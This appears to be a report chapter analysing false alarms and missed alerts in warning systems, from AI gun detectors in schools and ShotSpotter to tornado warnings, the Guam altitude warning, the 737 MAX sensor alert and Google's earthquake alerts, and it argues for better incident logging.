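The two statements about how often alerts are false are not equivalent. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says that the lawsuit cites the Inspector General for the higher figure. The Baltimore Banner's account of the report says only that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police. Staff would also not need to notify the police about an alert on a toy gun, which might be a reasonable warning, or on an officer's pistol, which might be a nuisance alarm. Most of the other 99% were probably false alarms, given how rare guns in schools are, but the published figure is not enough to establish that.

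The finding on bias is also narrow. The investigators noted that the software looks only at objects and does not consider race or gender. Such software can still make more errors with some groups than others, for example if dark hands and dark objects are harder to separate in poor light. Ruling this out would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students. The finding also does not cover the people who passed the alert on, whom Allen's grandfather and the students' lawyer have questioned.

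### The model, the human check and the message chain

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". There were at least three possible failure points at Kenwood.

The model gave a false alarm, although Omnilert and the superintendent at the time both defended the system in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The company has also claimed that its product "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools, common office objects", as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. An alert for a bag of crisps conflicts with that claim, but one error is weak evidence against a claim with no number in it. The alleged 90% rating adds little. If the district's other alerts had similar ratings and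 nearly all were harmless, the rating cannot be the probability that a gun is present.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 7,000 cameras the district reports, that is one false alarm per camera about every 19 months. By that measure the model may be very good, but the same figure can make the product sound excellent or poor depending on the denominator, which a later section discusses.

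The alert went through two human checks. Omnilert's staff forwarded the image "within seconds", in the company's words, because they thought it closely resembled a gun. The district's reviewers then caught the false alarm and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. A reviewer who has seconds to decide and believes that a missed gun is the worst possible outcome will forward most doubtful images, so the company's check was probably never going to remove many false alarms.

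The cancelled alert still led to an armed response because of how it was passed on. The district sends alerts to principals and other staff to keep them informed, so the principal had no part in validating this one. But the text message gave the principal a link to the image that still worked after the cancellation. The cancellation arrived as another message, which someone looking at an enlarged photograph could easily miss. The resource officer then received a screenshot, which could not show any later correction. An alert is cancelled in time only if everyone who could act on it knows about the cancellation. Omnilert now says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled", but nobody can guarantee that with text messages and screenshots, which is a good argument for the Inspector General's preference for the app.

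The decisive failure was arguably in the message chain, but the model's false alarm also matters because frequent false alarms give messages more chances to go wrong. At 12 false alarms a day, there would be about 2,160 in a 180-day school year. A procedure that loses only one cancellation in 2,000 would send police to a harmless student about once a year. The recommendations The Baltimore Banner lists would make the message chain more reliable but would not change the number of false alarms.

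A report form with a single "cause" field would have left out most of this. The provider could enter "user error" and the district "false detection", and both would be partly true. A useful form would record what the model did, what each reviewer did and when, and who had received the cancellation before anyone acted.

### Gunshot detectors and missing ground truth

Everyone agrees that there was no gun at Kenwood, but police who respond to alerts from gunshot detectors often cannot determine whether a gun was fired. In the best-known system, ShotSpotter, microphones on roofs and lamp posts pick up loud bangs, software estimates where they came from, and the company's reviewers listen to the recording before they alert the police. Officers who reach the spot may find cartridge cases, a victim or a witness, but much more often they find nothing. The noise may have been a firework, a shot from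 a revolver, which does not eject its cases, or a shot by someone who picked up the cases and left.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that ShotSpotter had classed as probable gunshots. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 9.1% of them. In New York City, the Comptroller's 2024 audit of the police department's ShotSpotter contract found that officers confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled.

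The company, now called SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Much of the gap arises because the company counts an alert as correct unless the police tell it otherwise, and officers who find nothing have little reason to file a correction. A consulting firm that SoundThinking hired reviewed the figures, but it relied on the same customer reports.

New York's figures for June 2023 show how much depends on the alerts that nobody could resolve. Police responded to 940 alerts that month.

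| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

The records show only that between 13% and 95% of all alerts were true, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. Critics who call every unconfirmed alert false arrive at 13%, while the company's method gives a figure near 95%. The unfounded alerts alone make up 5% of all alerts, ten times the company's stated ceiling for false positives, although the police and the company may classify alerts differently.

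A log of gunshot alerts should allow three results: confirmed, refuted and unresolved. Anyone who publishes a rate from the log should give its lowest and highest possible values, depending on how the unresolved alerts are counted. To narrow that range, investigators could take a random sample of unresolved alerts and either compare them with emergency calls and camera footage or have acoustic experts listen to the recordings without knowing how the company had classified them. Neither method would settle every case, but a few hundred carefully studied alerts would probably reveal more about accuracy than tens of thousands that officers closed after a quick look.

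### Warning signals at railway crossings

American rail rules have distinguished misses from false alarms since the 1990s. Part 234 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the lights and gates at level crossings, which are automatic but don't need AI. A miss, called an activation failure, occurs when the signals do not warn drivers at least 20 seconds before a train arrives, or do not show that a train is on the crossing. A false alarm, called a false activation, occurs when a condition that needs correction or repair sets off the signals, so drivers see a warning when it is safe to cross.

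The second definition takes the cause of an activation into account. If the gates close for a train that then stops short of the crossing, drivers wait unnecessarily, but this does not count as a false activation because the equipment needs no repair. This definition works for a track circuit, which an engineer can test, but it would work badly for a gun detector, because even a properly functioning model gives false alarms and there may be no broken part to find.

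A railway must report every activation failure to its regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, within 15 days, but it does not have to report a false activation. It must also telephone within 24 hours if an activation failure is involved in a collision between a train and a road user. When a railway employee, a police officer or a highway official reports a false activation to the railway, it must investigate promptly, warn train crews and the police, and arrange other protection for road traffic until it has made the repair. It must also keep a record for at least a year, which federal inspectors can ask to see.

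One sensible reason for this difference is that an activation failure can kill someone the first time it happens, while a false activation usually delays drivers by a few minutes. Another is that drivers notice false activations and complain, so the railway tends to hear of the fault without the regulator's help. But drivers who have often waited when no train came may start to steer around the gates, and this danger grows with repeated false activations. Because railways keep these records themselves, the regulator cannot readily see which crossings or equipment types produce the most false activations.

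The case for reporting only misses is much weaker for gun detectors than for railway crossings. A false activation at a crossing stops traffic, which is the safe response when in doubt, whereas a false gun alert can bring armed officers to a teenager, and one sudden movement could be fatal. Complaints are also a poor substitute for reports, because students normally never learn that reviewers looked at their image and dismissed it. The railways' duty to investigate, protect people in the meantime and keep a record would suit schools well. Under the railways' exemption from reporting, however, the Kenwood alert would have gone only into the district's own files, and other districts that use Omnilert would have had to learn of it from the news.

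## What repeated false alarms do to the people who receive them

Drivers who steer around crossing gates after too many false activations show what researchers call the cry-wolf effect: people respond less, or later, to a warning that has often been wrong. This effect is the usual argument for recording false alarms that did no harm at the time. The argument has four steps:

1. People respond less to a source of alarms that is often wrong.
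2. When an alarm is eventually true, a slow or absent response causes harm.
3. The harm comes long after the false alarms, and people blame it on whoever failed to respond.
4. Somebody therefore has to record the false alarms as they happen, because afterwards it is too late to prevent the harm and hard to trace its cause.

False alarms also waste time and money, and sometimes reduce safety, on the day they occur, even if nobody's trust changes. These immediate harms are a separate reason to record false alarms, and they are easier to establish than a change in trust.

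The cry-wolf effect concerns compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds. People also depend on an alarm through reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), false alarms tend to reduce compliance and misses tend to reduce reliance. A school that raises the cut-off to win back its guards' compliance may therefore lose some of their reliance if they learn about the guns the system now misses.

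### Tornado warnings

The best field evidence comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each one. It counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of all warnings that are false alarms, is about 75%.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a regression to compare US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). The regression controlled for other influences, such as each tornado's intensity and the length of the advance warning. A false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. However, casualty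 figures don't show how people responded to the warnings, and places with many false alarms might also have had weaker houses or fewer shelters that the regression didn't account for.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents soon after 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. Their coefficients imply that people in a county with a ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter as opposed to doing nothing. However, the 804 people lived in only 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the whole pattern. The response rate was only 11%.

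The respondents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly 65% of them rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. The actual false-alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but their own ratings did not. Repeated false alarms may change people's habits without their noticing, or the ratio may be correlated with something else about the county that affects behaviour.

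*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such pattern. It surveyed 4,162 adults online in the south-eastern United States, and the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. The ratios averaged about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. This limited variation makes an effect harder to detect. Even so, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a ratio ten points higher could have been associated with anywhere from 6% lower to 15% higher odds of acting. That range excludes the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found, so the two studies seem to disagree.

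In the same surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. This could mean that false alarms make people careful, or that people who take shelter every time have more reason to remember the times when nothing came. When asked how they would react after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act.

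Looking for more information after a warning takes time, though it is different from ignoring the warning. A resident of Carnation, a town in Washington state with a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again she would probably panic and then wait to find out whether it was real. Surveys that record only whether people acted would miss this delay.

Lim and colleagues note that the Weather Service's false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but the service also detects a smaller share of tornadoes and gives less notice of them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a researcher attributes the change to "a higher threshold for warning" rather than to any change in skill. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still has merit.

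### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control software gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. It found no cry-wolf effect. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft.

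Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The controllers they studied also had fairly good alerts, since more than half were true. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. The estimate was based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may count some true alerts that controllers ignored as nuisance alerts, and those are the cases that matter for the cry-wolf argument.

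*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a much worse system in West African upper airspace. It gave 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them to be false. Two true alerts were too few to show whether the controllers had become slower to respond. But the experts could still use the log to find causes, including a technical fault that misaligned aircraft positions from different sensors. Repeated false alarms are therefore worth recording even if nobody's response changes, because the records can reveal faults that can be fixed.

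### Experiments on warnings and AI advice

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds to drivers and asked on which side of the road a hazard appeared. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and a series of beeps made the 46 participants respond faster even when it came a tenth of a second late. In the second, some beeps sounded without a hazard, and participants ignored the beeps at both reliability levels tested.

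That is a clear cry-wolf effect, but the setting was unusual because the participants were already watching for hazards and lost little by ignoring the beeps. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false.

People can also trust a faulty source too much. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified cases with help from a biased AI. The study found no significant difference in how readily they followed its false positives and its false negatives, although the researchers had expected them to follow the false positives more readily. Telling participants that the AI could make errors reduced the number of errors they copied. People can discount a source only if they learn that it has been wrong, and it is much easier to notice that a predicted tornado never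 came than that a classification was wrong. Someone who passes a gun alert to the police and never hears what they found may go on trusting the system.

Lost trust may also be slow to return. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes an experiment in which image classifications from a mock-up AI got worse and then better. Participants' trust fell when the classifications got worse and did not return to its original level after they improved. The experiment measured trust by what people said about the system, which may differ from how they would respond to an alarm. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that repairing a bad detector will restore the guards' response to its alarms.

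### When people have reason to ignore an alarm

These studies may disagree partly because they differ in what a response costs and what it can achieve. By much the same reasoning as for choosing a cut-off, responding is worthwhile when *p*, the share of alarms that are true, is greater than *C* / *L*, where *C* is the cost of responding and *L* is the harm that a response would prevent if the alarm were true.

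An air traffic controller can check a collision alert by glancing at two aircraft on a screen. Because missing a true alert could lead to a collision, the glance is worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,000 is true, and a sensible controller will keep checking. Driving to a shelter at night is a much greater burden, so a run of false alarms could reasonably persuade a family to stay at home. A family with nowhere safe to go gains almost nothing by responding to a warning, so more accurate warnings would hardly change what they do.

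Even quick checks can take a lot of time when there are many false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, cites a large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If each check took ten minutes, analysts would spend about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year, for each true alert they found. An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000. Doctors examining the bowel can check an AI alert at a glance, yet in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* only the system with fewer false positives significantly improved detection.

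Understanding why an alarm sounded might also affect how people respond, but there is little evidence for this. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. The definition people gave did not predict whether they acted on warnings. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested different types of alarm for subway baggage checks. When the system was right 70% of the time, participants preferred alarms that indicated how likely a threat was. That preference does not show that operators would respond better to such alarms after months of false ones.

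This reasoning suggests that, in gun detection, the first step of the cry-wolf argument will hold for some recipients more than others. A reviewer who can dismiss a picture of a crisp packet in seconds is in much the same position as a controller. Police officers on their way to a school have to treat the report as true until they arrive, and teachers who have locked their doors usually cannot check it at all. False alarms are likely to harm the responses of these officers and teachers more, although no field study has measured this for gun detectors.

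### Blame and missing records

For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and tried to respond to it, although forecasters and journalists often blame complacency when people fail to shelter. Many of the survivors had no safe place to go, and most of the dead lived in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews could not include the people who died, some of whom may have ignored the warnings.

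These interviews support the claim that people blame the person who failed to respond. They give less support to the rest of the cry-wolf argument, because the cause that the blame concealed was a lack of shelters, not a history of false alarms.

Investigators can sometimes trace harm back to false alarms. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service found that frequent sirens had desensitised many residents, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Service had a record of every warning and of whether a tornado followed, which most users of AI alarms lack. Simmons and Sutter needed such a record for their regression. Nobody could run a similar regression on school gun detectors, because schools and providers publish so little about their alerts. The best argument for the fourth step is probably that without a log, an investigator cannot show whether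 false alarms contributed to a slow response.

Security teams already have a measure that could reveal alert fatigue before it causes harm. The survey of security research defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision. It defines alert fatigue as present when this rate, or the false-positive rate, exceeds what a site can tolerate. A school could track the same thing by recording when someone opened each alert and what they decided. If guards opened 98% of alerts within a minute in September and 70% in March, the school would have evidence of a problem before a real gun appeared. It could also stage alarms to test how quickly guards respond to a true one.

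### Costs on the day

False alarms take up people's time even when they don't produce a cry-wolf effect. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that people in the US spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. If three-quarters of that time was due to false alarms, they cost about $2 billion a year, although many people probably carried on with what they were doing. Each of the 818 gunshot alerts that New York police could not confirm in June 2023 took officers away from other work. Nautilus reports that one resident of Carnation leaves town every Wednesday, when the siren is tested.

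A single false alarm does more harm when it locks down a school. In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes employs analysts who confirm each detection before anyone alerts the school or the police, so the human check apparently failed too (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). If 1,000 students spent half an hour behind locked doors, they lost 500 hours in total, as much as 90,000 bag searches of 20 seconds each would take. Some of them will also have believed there was a gunman in the building. The direct harm was even worse at Kenwood, where police handcuffed a student.

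Within a day or so of the alarm, the principal told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on a school campus". This moved attention from the software to the student's behaviour. The alert would have been false even if the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

The district pays $250,000 for the system, but Jacobs reports that it gave no figures for confirmed threats or false alarms. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns across its customers. Without knowing how many alerts the company's analysts passed on, we can't use that figure to estimate how often a school will lock down over a harmless object such as a clarinet.

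No rule like the FDA's required ZeroEyes or the district to report the lockdown, although the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor could both have recorded it. Under the OECD's definitions, the lockdown was an incident if it harmed anyone and arguably a hazard if it did not, because police were responding to a nonexistent gun in a building full of children. But neither register would have received the district's other false alarms, which are the ones the cry-wolf argument concerns.

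### The trial at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a CurvePoint product that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the system kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%". In November 2026, it was reported that the school had turned the system off.

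Even 95% might have been too low. If it meant that 95% of unarmed students would not set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have had about 50 false alarms every morning. Hempfield kept its existing walk-through detector throughout, so turning off Wi-AI did not leave the entrance unguarded. A later section covers alarms that staff switch off without a replacement.

The false alarms probably did little direct harm, since the district is getting its money back and TechSpot mentions no lockdown. Hempfield is the harder of the two school cases for an incident scheme to record, because the problem was a rate of error over months, with no date, victim or single event to enter on a form. The OECD's definitions allow for "a series of events", but a monitor that depends on news reports could not have recorded the false alarms until the school had given up on the system.

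CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, also says that Hempfield was a "testing and evaluation site" and not an operational deployment. A reporting scheme that covered only systems in full use would exclude such a trial. The grid's standard similarly exempts trips that staff cause during on-site testing, but students on their way to class set off the alerts at Hempfield. Several other Pennsylvania schools had agreed to help train the same product, and they would have had good reason to read about false alarms from water bottles and binders while their own trials were running.

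## Null outputs and silent failures

Staff sometimes switch off a warning system because it gives too many false alarms. In 1995 the FAA did this on the US island of Guam, where the system warned air traffic controllers about aircraft flying too low. Two and a half years later a Boeing 747 hit a hill while coming in to land, and the system gave no alert, just as it would have given none if every aircraft had been at a safe height.

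A null output is the absence of a usable output when one was due. For a system that answers requests, such as a loan-scoring program, an output is due whenever somebody submits a case. Null outputs are harder to identify in alarm systems, which should be silent most of the time. A workable rule is to count any period when the system could not have given an alert if the condition it monitors for had arisen. If a gun detector crashes at midnight and restarts at 6 a.m., the log should show six hours of null output, even if nobody carried a gun past the camera.

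### Five kinds of silence

A guard who sees no alert from a gun detector may be looking at any of five situations.

| Situation | What happened | Null output? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct silence | The software examined the scene, and there was no gun | No |
| Miss | The software examined the scene and scored a real gun below the cut-off | No, it is a wrong output |
| Crash or timeout | The software stopped, or finished too late to be of use | Yes |
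| Disabled or uncovered function | Someone turned detection off, or no camera running it had a view of the place | Yes, unless those who rely on it know about the gap |
| Abstention | The software examined the scene and left the decision to a person because its score was in an uncertain range | Only if nobody takes over the case |

Misses and crashes need different remedies, since lowering the cut-off may reduce misses but won't fix a crash. Known gaps are an exception because a planned shutdown isn't a failure if everyone affected has made other arrangements. The deployer should still log it as reduced coverage.

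A disguised null is harder to spot, because the system shows a default or out-of-date value as if it were current. For example, a child-protection tool that cannot reach a family's records might fill in the average score, or a gun detector might examine the same harmless image all afternoon because the camera feed has frozen. Staff will act on these outputs, and anyone who later calculates the system's accuracy will probably include them. The simplest protection is to label every output with the time of its newest input and a list of any missing inputs.

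### The altitude warning on Guam

The Guam system, which was not AI, compared each aircraft's actual or predicted altitude with a stored safe minimum. When the altitude was too low, it alerted a controller, who could warn the pilots. It originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Staff prepared new settings in 1993 and put them into operation in February 1995. These settings blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles, so the system covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, or 3.6% of the original area, and the airport was well outside that ring.

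Staff reportedly agreed on the change as a temporary fix for nuisance alarms, but they did not record the agreement. An FAA evaluation team noted the blocked alerts in July 1995 as a point of information, which required no follow-up. The next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention them.

The crash on 6 August 1997 killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a working system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022). That was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew and the crew to climb. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's errors and listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor.

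A warning might not have saved the flight. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) describes a second altitude warning that appeared on another radar display about six seconds before impact. The controller was no longer monitoring the flight and did not notice it. The captain also failed to react properly to an automatic altitude callout in the cockpit and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. However, the blocked system would have given both an audible and a visual alarm, almost a minute earlier than the second warning.

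NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) calls the blocking of alerts "neither a fluke nor a malfunction", because staff had done it on purpose. A scheme that collects only malfunctions could therefore have left it out. The definition of a null output depends on whether the people who relied on the warning knew it was off, regardless of whether it was turned off intentionally. Investigators could not find the notice to pilots that the 1995 evaluation had mentioned.

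Nuisance alarms were a real problem for the staff. After the FAA restored the system with settings meant to reduce false alerts, controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the blocking had prevented about 16,000 of them over two and a half years.

### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An "AOA Disagree" message should appear when their readings differ, so that pilots know one of them may be wrong. The alert compares two numbers and does not use AI.

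In its *Final Committee Report*, the US House Transportation Committee traced how the message stopped working. In 2015 Boeing complained to its software supplier, Collins, that the message could appear when one sensor was sending invalid data, which would make the comparison meaningless. Such data is much like a disguised null. Collins solved the problem by having the software check that a separate angle-of-attack indicator was on display before it showed the message. But the indicator was an optional extra, and the message could never appear without it, so the message worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the original complaint was resolved and accepted the change. According to the report, nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed the side effect until tests in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft.

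Boeing put off the repair until 2020. One employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots what they might be missing, and a colleague suggested a less urgent notice to airlines, but Boeing sent neither. By the time a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which it knew the message did not work. The flight manuals still described the message, so a pilot who did not see it could reasonably have concluded that the two sensors agreed.

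Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* denies that the company deactivated the alert "intentionally or otherwise" and attributes the problem to a feature that "was not activated as intended", a distinction that makes no difference to a pilot. Boeing also maintained that the alert was not a safety feature. Its engineers reached that view in 2017, and a company review board confirmed it in December 2018, according to a Boeing statement published by ASDNews (2019). The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert, but held that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

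Both 737 MAX crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack data, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing message had made the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. This doesn't show that the message would have saved anyone, since no crew procedure depended on it. But the FAA's argument is the better basis for a log, because it depends on whether an alert appears when the manual says it will, which is a matter of fact. Whether an alert is safety-critical is a matter of opinion, and here the opinion came from the company that would have to repair it.

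### The gun detector at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025 a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed another student and then himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection software, the same AI product as at Kenwood, was running but gave no alert for his pistol.

The district and Omnilert explained the missing alert differently. In Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), a district spokesperson says the student was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert says the gun was out of view. In its statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert says the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at another part of the room. The recorded footage would show whether the software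 missed a pistol that was in the picture but too small to recognise, or whether the pistol was outside the area the cameras covered.

Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that this was "not an issue of malfunction" (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). If the company's account is accurate, that is correct for the software, but it is less convincing for the service as a whole. If the district had told teachers only that the school had gun detection, they had reason to think the cafeteria was covered, and the silence was a null output. If the district had told them which areas were covered, this was a known gap. Either way, a deployer's log should record the event and give the cause as "area not covered", because the remedy is to move or add cameras, not to retrain the model. Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running detection on all eligible cameras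 where feasible.

An alert might not have changed the outcome. The company says its system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon, and the shooting was over in 17 seconds.

### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in phones to detect earthquakes and warn people before the strongest shaking reaches them. A "Be Aware" alert, for light shaking, is an ordinary notification. A "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

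At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that Google's system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 about seven seconds after the earthquake began, and that its estimate never rose above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases roughly 22,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts and about half a million Be Aware alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google's researchers later simulated the earthquake with an improved algorithm, which produced 10 million Take Action alerts. The phones' data may have been good enough for a proper warning at the time, since a rival smartphone network gave up to 58 seconds' notice of strong shaking (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton,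 2024, *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*).

Most of those 10 million people were probably asleep, and they could not tell this failure from a dead phone. The system was working and covered the area but produced a wrong estimate, so each absent Take Action alert was a miss, not a null output. It is also unclear whether the system used AI. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, describe its methods without mentioning machine learning.

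Google first told the BBC that the system had "performed well", and its researchers published the figures more than two years later. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a Google article published in the same month as those figures, describes the system's performance in three other earthquakes and reports that the median error of its first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. The median can be low even when a few errors are very large, and those large errors leave millions of people without a warning.

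### Why silence goes unreported

A false alarm happens at a specific time and place and usually annoys someone who can report it, while a null output gives users no such event to notice. Nobody on Guam could have reported a missing alert at a particular moment, because nobody was expecting one. An FAA evaluation team noted the blocked alerts two years before the crash, and Boeing's own tests revealed the missing message before anyone was hurt. Both discoveries came from checks on the system rather than user reports.

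Feedback forms often add to the underreporting of silent failures. Google attaches its survey to the alert, so people who received no alert cannot answer it. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking. That figure helps measure false alarms but not missed alerts. After a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, Google collected 67,056 responses through its alerts. A separate US Geological Survey questionnaire, also open to people who had received no alert, collected 55.

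A silent failure can look like an improvement. For example, a detector that someone has turned off gives no false alarms, so it will look perfect in a monthly report that counts only false alarms.

When harm follows a missing alert, somebody has to show that the alert would have prevented it. The European Commission's draft guidance treats downtime as a possible malfunction, but makes it reportable only if the serious harm would probably not have occurred without the downtime. Investigators can trace what people did after a false alarm, but when an alert is missing they have to estimate what a controller or a teacher would have done with it, as the NTSB did with its 64 seconds.

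### Making silence visible

Deployers and providers have four main ways to detect a silence before it does harm.

A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Android phones do something similar when they are plugged in and stationary, reporting to Google that they are available to detect earthquakes. If a camera's heartbeat stops, the control room knows within minutes. But heartbeats reveal only crashes and lost connections, so they would not have exposed the failures of the Guam system or the cafeteria camera at Antioch, which would both have kept sending normal signals.

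A test input is a case where the tester already knows the right response. After the Guam crash, the FAA flew its own aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the altitude warning would sound, and discovered an area of blocked alerts at Florence, South Carolina. At Antioch, police accidentally provided a test when the same cafeteria camera detected their drawn guns. This shows that the software was working, but not that the camera had a useful view. Boeing's 2015 retest did not help because it covered the complaint but not the message's main function. Tests should therefore cover every configuration in use and check that the alert reaches the person meant to receive it.

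Frequent tests limit how long a silent failure can last. If a fault starts at a random moment and the next test is certain to reveal it, discovery takes on average half the interval between tests. That is about 15 days with monthly tests and 12 hours with daily ones, compared with the 30 months for which alerts were blocked on Guam.

The third method is to compare the outputs that were due with those the system delivered. This is easy for a system that answers requests. If a bank submits 10,000 applications and receives 9,940 scores, it has 60 cases to explain. For alarms, someone has to work out afterwards where the condition occurred. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, did this for the April 2025 earthquake. They divided the region into squares of about 324 square kilometres, used shaking maps and public reports to decide which squares should have had an alert, and classified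 each one as alerted in time, alerted late, missed or falsely alerted. They then counted the people living in those squares, assuming that everyone had a working phone.

| Alert level | In time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be Aware | 90% | Very few | 9% |
| Take Action | Almost none | About 1% | 99% |

About 8 million people experienced shaking strong enough for a Take Action alert. Only about 117,000 of them were in squares that received one, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking arrived. Most had already received a Be Aware alert, which was useful because the earthquake happened at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night those alerts would not have woken most people. A single success rate for the whole system would have hidden this, so a log should record a separate rate for each alert level.

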